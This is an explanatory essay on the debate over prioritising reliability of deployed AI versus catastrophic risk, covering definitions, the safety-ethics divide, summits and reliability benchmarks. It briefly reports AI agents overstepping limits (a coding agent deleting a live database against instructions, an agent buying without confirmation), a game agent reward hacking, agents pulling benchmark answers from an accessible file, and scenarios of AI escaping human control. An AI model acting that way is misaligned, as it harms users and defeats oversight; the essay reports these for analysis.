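# Should AI safety put the reliability of deployed systems before catastrophic risk?

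## What is the disagreement about?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It took shape in the mid-2010s, and people in the field disagree about which harms to deal with first. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. A group of engineers offers to halve the error rate of an AI assistant that doctors and nurses already use to summarise patients' records. Another group wants to study whether a far more capable model, not yet built, could escape human control. The hospital project will very likely do some good, and the funder can check by counting errors before and after. The study of future models may find nothing, but it could help avert a disaster far larger than any a hospital could cause.

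One side would fund engineers to make the AI that is in use now, or soon will be, perform dependably. It wants governments to judge AI on tested evidence, as they judge aircraft and medicines. The other side would fund research on catastrophic risk, because a society cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster it does not survive. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about values, but a good deal of the dispute comes from people using the same words for different things.

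### The basic terms

Reliability is how dependably a system does its intended job under stated conditions each time it runs. If the hospital assistant reads the same record a hundred times and leaves the patient's penicillin allergy out of two of the summaries, it has a reliability problem, however good the other ninety-eight are. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those the developers built and tested for, for example after the hospital changes its record software. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, takes its definitions of both from an international technical standard. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers can specify each of those terms and test against it, which is much of their appeal. The tests need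 to cover the whole deployed system, meaning the model together with the software, people and procedures around it, including a nurse who double-checks allergies.

A tail risk has a low probability and very large consequences. A chatbot that gives one user in many millions the missing step for a biological weapon would be an example. Low odds per use can add up, as a calculation by the AI researcher Andrew Critch makes plain. If some AI operation happens a million times, and we want to be just 55% sure that none of the million ends in disaster, each one has to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%. (The sum treats the operations as independent, and a million copies of one model may well not be.)

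Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, whether or not humanity could recover, such as an AI-assisted attack that takes down a country's power grid for weeks. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for instance if AI systems took control of the world's institutions and never gave it back.

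People often use "tail" and "catastrophic" interchangeably, but "tail" describes how probable an outcome is and "catastrophic" describes how large it is. Some of the researchers who worry most about AI do not think disaster is improbable. The essay *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with at least human-level ability in all areas) "safe" if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Aviation regulators do not use "safe" this way, and people who do are worried about an outcome they consider too likely to be called a "tail risk".

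A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, as opposed to failing through lack of skill. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives a standard example. Developers rewarded an agent for scoring points in a racing game, assuming that points meant winning. The agent learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. It was reliable at scoring points, but its developers had wanted it to win, which is one reason to distinguish reliability from safety.

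### Three questions that run together

"Should reliability come before catastrophic risk?" can be a question about what researchers should work on, what rules should require of companies, or what the word "safety" should cover. Answering one does not commit anyone to an answer to the others. A funder might think that research money should go to work on controlling future models, because hardly anyone else will pay for it, and also that the law should for now require tested error rates, because inspectors can check those. The same funder might call both of them safety.

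Critch's overriding aim is to prevent extinction, but Critch supports rules about present-day fairness and thinks more research on robustness would do little for that aim. In a 2020 post, Critch scored existing research areas by how much they would help to prevent extinction or something comparably bad. Robustness to changed conditions got one out of ten, fairness in machine learning got six, and accountability got eight. Critch describes the scores as entirely subjective. Robustness scored low because Critch expected companies to fund it anyway, since they cannot sell products without it. They will at least pay for the reliability that customers notice, though patients may need more. Fairness and accountability scored higher because companies can easily resist a rule when they can say that nobody knows how to comply with it, so researchers who solve the technical problem early make the rule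 possible. Critch also wanted the term "AI safety" to cover self-driving cars as well as superintelligence.

### What should "safety" cover?

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineers' usual definition, on which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In AI, they argue, the word has since spread to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as the low mood that some people report after heavy chatbot use. On this account, researchers who study bias and researchers who study extinction both took up the word after safety engineers did. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the spread is a good thing, but they quote John Tasioulas, an Oxford ethicist, complaining that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit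 in Britain stretched the concept to "pretty much all values under the sun".

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the fullest defence of a broad meaning of "AI safety". They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition but still act as though the field were really about catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They hold that it should explain why the central research programmes belong to one field, and that using it should help to reduce harm.

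Critics argue that defining AI safety by catastrophe explains the field poorly, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, so a definition that separates the two divides a single phenomenon.

On reducing harm, they compare a research community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction with one that considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The second community ignores useful work and experts. It also separates researchers by whether they accept the catastrophic framing. Two teams could run much the same experiment on a present-day model, and only the team that already accepts that framing would present its result as a lesson about future systems. Companies could also talk about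 safety in the far future while resisting effective rules now.

One worry is that work on catastrophes would then lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it does not, but they offer no estimate.

The broad definition seems right as a claim about what "safety" means, but it is weaker as a claim about results. A community that funds work on merit alone will do better than one that also restricts what it funds, provided that it can judge merit, which is hard here. Nobody has a good estimate of how valuable a study of escape from human control is. A community that tries to fund the best work may therefore fund the work that is easiest to measure, and a protected budget for catastrophic risk would be a crude but defensible correction. So a funder can fully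 accept the broad definition and still not know whom to fund.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so the argument does not favour the reliability side as such either. That definition would exclude many governance proposals, as well as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. They also see no analogue in traditional engineering for harms from autonomous AI agents.

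An older distinction may be more useful to someone deciding what to fund. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, separated safety from existential safety and asked how they connect. They wrote that the AI of 2020 was too limited to pose an existential risk but did pose ordinary safety problems, such as crashes of self-driving cars. Solutions to these problems might matter a great deal later if they generalised to more powerful systems. A technique that worked on weak systems but failed on strong ones could instead do harm by giving people a false sense of security. Problems that few would call safety problems, such as unfair or unaccountable systems, could also become existential once AI had enough influence over how societies run. On this account, the important question about present-day work is whether it will carry over to more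 powerful systems, and Critch and Krueger treated that as a research question in its own right.

They focused on extinction rather than catastrophe in general because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. They did not claim that existential safety overrides everything else.

### How the dispute took shape

Speculation about dangerous machines is old, but *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates formal work on existential risk from AI to the 2000s, when researchers began to apply decision theory to the problem. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide audience. Around 2015, people worried about this risk adopted the name "AI safety". According to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an account by a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute, they did so partly to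 make the subject respectable by including things like self-driving cars that do not crash. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the technical agenda that followed in 2016, had this broader scope and made reliability part of the field's founding programme. Its five problems included supervising systems that are hard for people to check and robustness to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations in which developers test a system and those in which people use it. The phrase "existential safety" came into use later to restore the narrower focus, according to the same account.

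AI ethics developed separately from AI safety. Its researchers studied harms that deployed systems were already causing. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field gained momentum as those harms became visible and documented. Its two main conferences date from 2018.

The two communities still mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. This may slightly overstate the separation, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both.

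For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model read 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and rate how far each engaged with the other field. The model classified 95.4% of them as disengaged. That figure is uncertain, because human coders at first agreed with the model only moderately and reached substantial agreement after reading its reasons. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 papers that tried to join the two fields did, nor did any of the 32 that attacked the other side. The dispute between ethics and safety has therefore hardly involved the engineering of dependable systems, and treating it as the same dispute as "reliability versus catastrophe" misrepresents both.

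The disagreement became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter in which it called on laboratories to pause their largest experiments and asked whether it was right to risk losing human control over civilisation. In May, according to Brookings, several hundred well-known figures signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

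*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) collects several of the sharp replies. A *Nature* editorial was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, agreed that bias and discrimination need urgent attention but considered the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat.

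Häggström expected both camps to tell each other to be quiet, but found that the demand came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Häggström openly sympathizes with the safety side, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count points the same way: 1.48% of ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, against 0.34% of safety papers. These are small numbers, some thirty papers in all. Häggström also argues that the critics are right to want the money moved if existential risk is a fantasy, but badly wrong if it is real. Complaints about distraction cannot settle whether the risk is real. Häggström also suggests dropping the labels "near-term" and "long-term", since by 2024 many experts expected the decisive advances within years.

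Governments at first tried to satisfy everyone. During the British summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that even this broad definition tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

The subject changed at the next big summit in the series, the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the new name as a move from safety to adoption. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," which the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes with approval. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement, but the United States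 did not (Associated Press, 2025). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit "a missed opportunity" (Tech Brew, 2025), while the software organisation Mozilla welcomed the friendlier attitude towards openly shared models.

At the Paris summit, existential risk lost its place on the agenda to investment and national advantage, not to tested performance, so the summit was not a win for reliability. Vance also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and the reliability he called for in his next sentence was that of power plants, not AI systems (The Washington Times, 2025).

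### The main positions

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes three camps through one manifesto each: people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and critics of present harms. It leaves out engineers who simply want the systems to work. Adding them, along with people who dislike having to choose between reliability and catastrophic risk, gives roughly the following positions.

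- Reliability first: researchers and regulators should concentrate on making the systems in use dependable and should judge them by tested evidence, a view with relatives in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" and in Kasirzadeh's case for a broader safety mandate.
- Catastrophe first: the priority is to prevent outcomes too large to learn from, and at the far end of this camp the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt or strictly control the most advanced development.
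- Present harms first: the Distributed AI Research Institute and other critics care most about who holds power over AI and who suffers from it, and would have communities refuse a harmful system even if it works exactly as designed.
- Acceleration: the investor Marc Andreessen and others hold that growth through technology will do more good than caution, and see regulation on either side's terms as an obstacle.
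- Urgent risks now, existential risks in due course: Brookings would give most effort to present problems while research on misalignment continues, an order that rested on a mid-2025 judgement, since overtaken, that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research.
- No general ranking: Harding and Kirk-Giannini would compare projects one by one on the harm they prevent, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would look for problems that both communities need solved, such as how to see what a model is doing inside.

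## How reliable are the AI systems now in use?

People who would put reliability first argue that the AI systems now in use fail too often and in ways their users cannot foresee. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe several such failures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mostly by agents, which are models that can act through software tools as well as answer questions. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, which uses the web on a customer's behalf, made a purchase without the customer's confirmation. New York City's chatbot gave business owners advice that would have led them to break the law. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer travelling to a family funeral that the airline would refund part of the fare afterwards. The airline refused, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

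These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Researchers have to give the same system the same task many times to measure that, but most published scores for agents come from a single try.

### What a single success rate leaves out

Developers usually sum up a model's performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, as the share of tasks it gets right. Suppose a model scores 80% and has an 80% chance of success on every task, each time it tries. Its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries at a task, which researchers call pass@4, is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. Its chance of succeeding all four times, called pass^4, is only 0.8⁴, or 41%.

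Another model might also score 80%, but by always solving the same four-fifths of the tasks and never the rest. Its pass@4 and pass^4 would then both be 80%. A company could learn which jobs to give this model and which to keep for its staff, which it could not do with a model that fails at random.

Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on how easily someone can check the work. A programmer with good automatic tests can run an agent four times and keep the version that works, so pass@k matters more. The hospital assistant that summarises patients' records gets one try per record, and nobody can tell which summary leaves out an allergy without checking the record. The hospital needs every summary to be right, so pass^k matters more there, with k equal to the number of patients.

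Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by calculating the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If a model gets five out of six runs right, there are 15 ways to pick four of the six, and only five of those groups contain no failure. Its estimated pass^4 on that task is therefore one third, while its pass@4 is 100%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to measure more than whether a system succeeds repeatedly. They looked at what engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and similar fields mean by reliability, found four recurring concerns, and turned them into twelve metrics.

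| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs reach the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (three) | How much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when a user rewords the request |
| Predictability (three) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right than on those it gets wrong (discrimination), and a combined score for both |
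| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the breaches are |

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), an agent works as an airline's customer-service clerk, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

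Each model tried each task five times, with randomness set to zero where the developer allowed it. The group then had another model reword the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They introduced faults such as timeouts into about a fifth of the agent's tool calls, and they renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A language model checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

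An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Its overall score is the mean over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in half its runs of a task scores 0 on that task. The score is 0.36 at p = 0.8 and about 0.96 at p = 0.99.

An agent that always fails gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1, because its results never vary. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, the least accurate of the 15 agents gets 17% of tasks right but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. The designers intended outcome consistency to describe the pattern of an agent's failures and accuracy to measure their number, so the two scores should be read together.

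Five runs are also too few to detect uncommon failures. An agent with a true success rate of 99% on a task will succeed in all five runs about 95% of the time, and will then look the same as an agent that never fails. Detecting much rarer failures takes far more runs.

The published scores differ from those in the group's first draft. The original formula scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, a mistake that four outside readers pointed out. The group also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they could access or from websites hosting copies of the benchmark, and blocked both.

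### What improved and what did not

Across models released over 26 months, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Newer models are clearly better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their real success rates. They also break rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common breach. Most models cope well when tools fail or formats change. Rewording a request causes more trouble, though the effect varies widely between models, so an agent that recovers from a server error may still mishandle a casually phrased request.

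Consistency improved little. From run to run, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, hardly improved on GAIA either, and for some of the newest models it got worse. Poor discrimination makes it harder to decide which outputs to check. An agent that gets 70% of its tasks right and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to find the mistakes.

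In the tracker's main table, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. This is partly because an agent that succeeds nearly every time on most tasks has to be consistent on them. So greater accuracy might eventually solve the reliability problem without anyone working on it directly.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to this objection in *New Paper*, a post announcing the first draft. They agree that reliability would stop mattering separately if accuracy were high enough, but for agents working alone where the stakes are high, they put "enough" at 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that handles a thousand cases a day makes ten mistakes a day at 99% accuracy, one a day at 99.9%, and one every hundred days at 99.999%. They did not think agents built on language models were on course to get there. A straight line through their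 own data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. That expectation may well be right, but their data are not a test of it.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because serious violations are rare and an average hides rare events. They calculate an agent's safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations (at most 1), then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that broke a rule in one task out of a hundred, always in the worst possible way, would score 0.99. Averaging that score with the other three would make a dangerous agent look better. The group therefore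 treats safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in safety.

This worry about tail risk at an airline's refund desk is much the same as the one that leads other researchers to put catastrophe first. But the metric's severity scale stops at events such as data loss, so a deleted database and a far larger disaster would both count as 1. The group also left out deliberate attacks and misalignment, and warns that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent could still pursue goals its user never intended.

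Rabanser and colleagues list other limits too. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the τ-bench accuracy score rests on just 26 airline tasks, so each task moves it by nearly four percentage points. They ran each benchmark with a single set of supporting software, and a different set could change the results. The language model that judged safety also makes mistakes. Setting the randomness to zero may have made agents look steadier than they are in normal use. The group also believes that its metrics could have exposed the weaknesses of the Replit agent, Operator and the New York chatbot before release, but this is a judgment made in hindsight, and it tested none of the three.

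### Models released since mid-2026

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, none released after May. Several later studies have measured the consistency of newer models, but not the other dimensions, and their results are mixed.

The most encouraging results come from short, simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four near-identical versions. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the families, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 85.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%.

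Successive versions of the same model differed widely. GPT-6 Astra had passed 83.4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 only 49.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on these questions vary very little between runs. On a single question, it has a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and a 97.5% chance of being right all four times (pass^4). Nearly all its remaining errors are on questions it gets wrong every time, which are easier to find and plan around than random errors.

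More computing time also helps. When Kelly and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5.5 reason longer, the share of families it passed rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, although it solved nearly every family at least once at either setting. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures, and about three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading images.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had answered incorrectly, so these percentages do not show how often the models fail at simple questions in general. Individual volunteers working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, while GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of the full set right.

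On longer tasks, there is still a wide gap between what a model can do and what it does every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 tasks in simulated business software, each run 20 times. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) runs each audit task eight times, and *OpenGameEval* (2026) tests programming inside a game engine. The table shows some of their results alongside those for simple questions. Because the number of runs differs, only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

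| Work | Model | One run | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions, 4 runs (Kelly and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Simple questions, 4 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs (*One Success Isn't Reliability*) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% |
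| Game programming, 5 runs (*OpenGameEval*) | Claude Fable 5 | 65.5% | 80.4% | 48.8% |
| Financial audits, 8 runs (*FinancialAuditBench*) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Financial audits, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |

Some newer models are more consistent than older ones of similar accuracy. On the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeds in 58.3% of single runs, about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it completes 46.9% of the tasks every time, nearly twice Sonnet's share. Astra was also more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 on the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), earning full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. But Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, so a user who can check several attempts might still prefer Opus.

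On the audit tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra is less consistent than OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both start at 44%, but over eight runs GPT-6 Astra falls to 13% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 18%. The same model can evidently be steady at one job and erratic at another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found large differences between models. On the same 50 tasks, results changed from run to run on 18% of them for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. A bank or a hospital therefore cannot rely on a general reliability ranking and has to test a model on the work it plans to give it.

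The near-plateau that Rabanser and colleagues found covers models up to May 2026 and may no longer hold. The newest models have become far more consistent on short questions. On long jobs, the share of tasks a model completes at least once is still commonly 30 percentage points or more above the share it completes every time. It is unclear whether that gap is closing, because no one has yet run the newest models through the Princeton tests that the older ones took. Inconsistency over long jobs would also hinder an agent trying to carry out a long and harmful plan.

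### How organisations work around unreliable agents

Many organisations use agents despite these problems, mainly by limiting how much they trust them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 people who build them, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results concern the 86 survey responses about systems in actual or pilot use. Developers reported that reliability was their biggest difficulty.

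Of the deployed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. People check the output of 74% of them. Just over half serve the organisation's own employees, who can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the sequence of tasks in advance and let the agent work only within it. One agent that helps engineers handle software faults can read the company's systems and write a report, but cannot change anything. Another, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies the risks.

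Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no standard set of test tasks and relied instead on users' feedback, expert review and comparisons between versions. In some jobs, such as insurance, a team may not learn of an AI agent's mistake until the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

Pan and colleagues recruited many of their participants from their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The study also covered models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and organisations may have loosened the limits since. Its more lasting lesson is that a deployed system can be much more reliable than the model inside it, because people and procedures catch the model's errors. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but is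 unacceptable if nobody reviews its work. However, human review costs money, and saving labour is the main reason for using agents. Employers will therefore be tempted to cut back on review as models improve, whether or not anyone has measured the improvement.

### The bar in safety-critical fields

None of these scores comes close to what engineers demand of a safety-critical system, one whose failure can injure people or do serious damage. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They also require flight-critical software to respond the same way every time, and nuclear regulators set mandatory response times for reactor computers. Success per task can't be converted directly into failures per flight hour, but the gap is clearly enormous.

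The National Academies, the leading scientific advisory body in the United States, examined machine learning in physical systems, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Its expert committee concluded that the technology does not yet meet the standards of safety engineering. Meeting them, in the committee's view, will take changes in research, training and engineering practice, and less attention to how an algorithm performs in isolation. The National Academies carried out the study under a contract with Open Philanthropy, a foundation better known in AI for funding work on catastrophic risk.

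*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a policy report for the New Lines Institute in Washington, quotes the committee's description of the safety gap between 95% and 99.99999999% as "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". A system at 95% fails once in 20 uses. At 99.99999999% it fails once in ten billion, a rate far too low for ordinary trial runs to confirm.

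Carchidi concludes that the US government should pay for a different kind of AI. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach before machine learning, works by applying rules that people have written down. It copes badly with anything its designers did not foresee, but within its limits it can guarantee a correct answer. Carchidi wants research on "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine such rules with machine learning, and makes four proposals:

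- Federal agencies should coordinate $1.5 billion of investment in neuro-symbolic AI for safety-critical uses over five years.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, should convene a group to work out how to evaluate such systems.
- A separate group should decide whether civilian AI that acts on its own needs a formal scale of "autonomy readiness levels".
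- The National Science Foundation should set up a research institute for one particular application, with $80 million to $100 million over five years.

Carchidi's evidence for this approach includes a test of planning with block-stacking puzzles. Researchers at Arizona State University gave the same puzzles to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and to Fast Downward, a symbolic planning program. The OpenAI model solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles but only 23.6% of those that needed 20 steps or more. Fast Downward solved all of them.

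The scores for o1-preview are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Carchidi's main point does not depend on them, since even a very high score on past puzzles does not guarantee a correct solution to the next one. A symbolic planner can provide that guarantee, but only if someone has first given it an accurate description of the situation. A self-driving car would still need machine learning to interpret its camera images, and if it misread the road, a provably correct planner could still produce the wrong plan. Kelly and colleagues found that most of the errors today's best models still make also come from misreading pictures.

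## Why put reliability first?

The case for putting reliability first has four premises:

1. Failures of deployed systems harm people now.
2. Work on these failures gets feedback, so engineers can tell whether it succeeds.
3. Methods and institutions built for present systems carry over to later ones.
4. Large disasters usually build up from ordinary failures.

Someone can accept that deployed systems do measurable harm and still think preventing catastrophe matters more. To persuade them, the reliability side has to show that work on present systems also makes catastrophes less likely, so it needs the claims about carry-over and build-up as well.

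No single author defends all four premises in this form. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), by Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest. It argues for a safety agenda that keeps unlikely catastrophes in view but gives most prominence to risks that people can already measure and reduce. Much of the rest of the argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the Princeton reliability tests.

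### Deployed systems already do harm

Epic, a company that makes hospital record software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on signs that doctors were already treating the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to show how hard it is to predict from tests alone how a complex model will behave in use.

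People who put catastrophe first don't dispute such cases, but they reply that the size of a possible disaster can outweigh its low odds. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills a billion people amounts, on average, to a million deaths, far more than any sepsis tool would cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody has a usable probability to put into the sum. Insurers can estimate the odds of a car accident from records of past accidents, and poker players can work out their odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no such records or rules, and forecasters' personal estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the result of the sum as a finding. But a probability isn't small just because it is unknown. If reasonable estimates range from negligible to alarming, a government still has to decide what to do about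 the alarming end, and the harm done by present systems is no guide to that decision.

Another objection, raised by Critch, is that companies will pay for reliability anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and has done best, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. When a car crashes, everyone can see whose car it was. Social media companies have faced much less pressure over the systems that choose what users see, because it is very hard to show that a particular feed caused a particular harm. So the market deals reasonably well with failures that people can trace, and public money would do more good if spent on failures they can't.

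Some people harmed by automated decisions don't know that a computer was involved. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates such decisions, has long centred its case for accountability on this problem. In its *Automating Society Report 2020*, it asked governments for public registers of the automated systems that public bodies use, and for binding rules to give researchers access to data. A family that loses a benefit can't contest the software's decision if nobody has told them that software was used. A low error rate wouldn't be enough to meet this demand for accountability, because a benefits system could be right 99.9% of the time and still leave nobody answerable to the families it wrongs.

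### Engineers can tell whether the work succeeds

Doctors can confirm sepsis, so researchers were able to discover the sepsis tool's failure by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. A researcher with a plan for controlling a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, has nothing comparable to check the plan against.

Kasirzadeh thinks putting reliability first matters most to lawmakers. They can require self-driving cars to obey speed limits without first deciding how likely superintelligence is. People who will never agree on the odds of extinction can still support such a rule, and a company can't satisfy it with a vague pledge to prevent catastrophe.

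Kasirzadeh also points to what safety researchers already do. With Balint Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. About two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk, and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. This is good evidence that AI safety is not just the study of extinction, but weaker evidence about what the field should prioritize, since the work researchers publish most may not be the work most needed. The review also leaves out the essays and unreviewed reports in which much of the debate about extinction took place.

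Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres take the demand for testing further than Kasirzadeh does. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that nobody can properly test an artificial general intelligence for safety, because it has no defined scope. An engineer who tests a bridge knows what traffic and winds it has to withstand. If a system is supposed to do anything for anyone in any setting, nobody can specify the conditions under which it has to work, so nobody can say when it has passed. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for specific tasks instead of trying to build general ones.

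Gebru and Torres are right that no set of tests can clear a general model for every use. A hospital can test its assistant on patients' records, but those tests don't cover whatever else someone might do with the model, and a company that sells the same model for a thousand purposes would have to test it for each one. It doesn't follow that nobody should build a general model, unless the untested uses are dangerous enough. The argument from scope doesn't establish that they are, because that is a claim about catastrophic or at least serious risk.

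Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with them here. They see greater generality as the normal direction of progress in computing, and want regulators to focus on how people use AI, with requirements on developers mostly limited to transparency.

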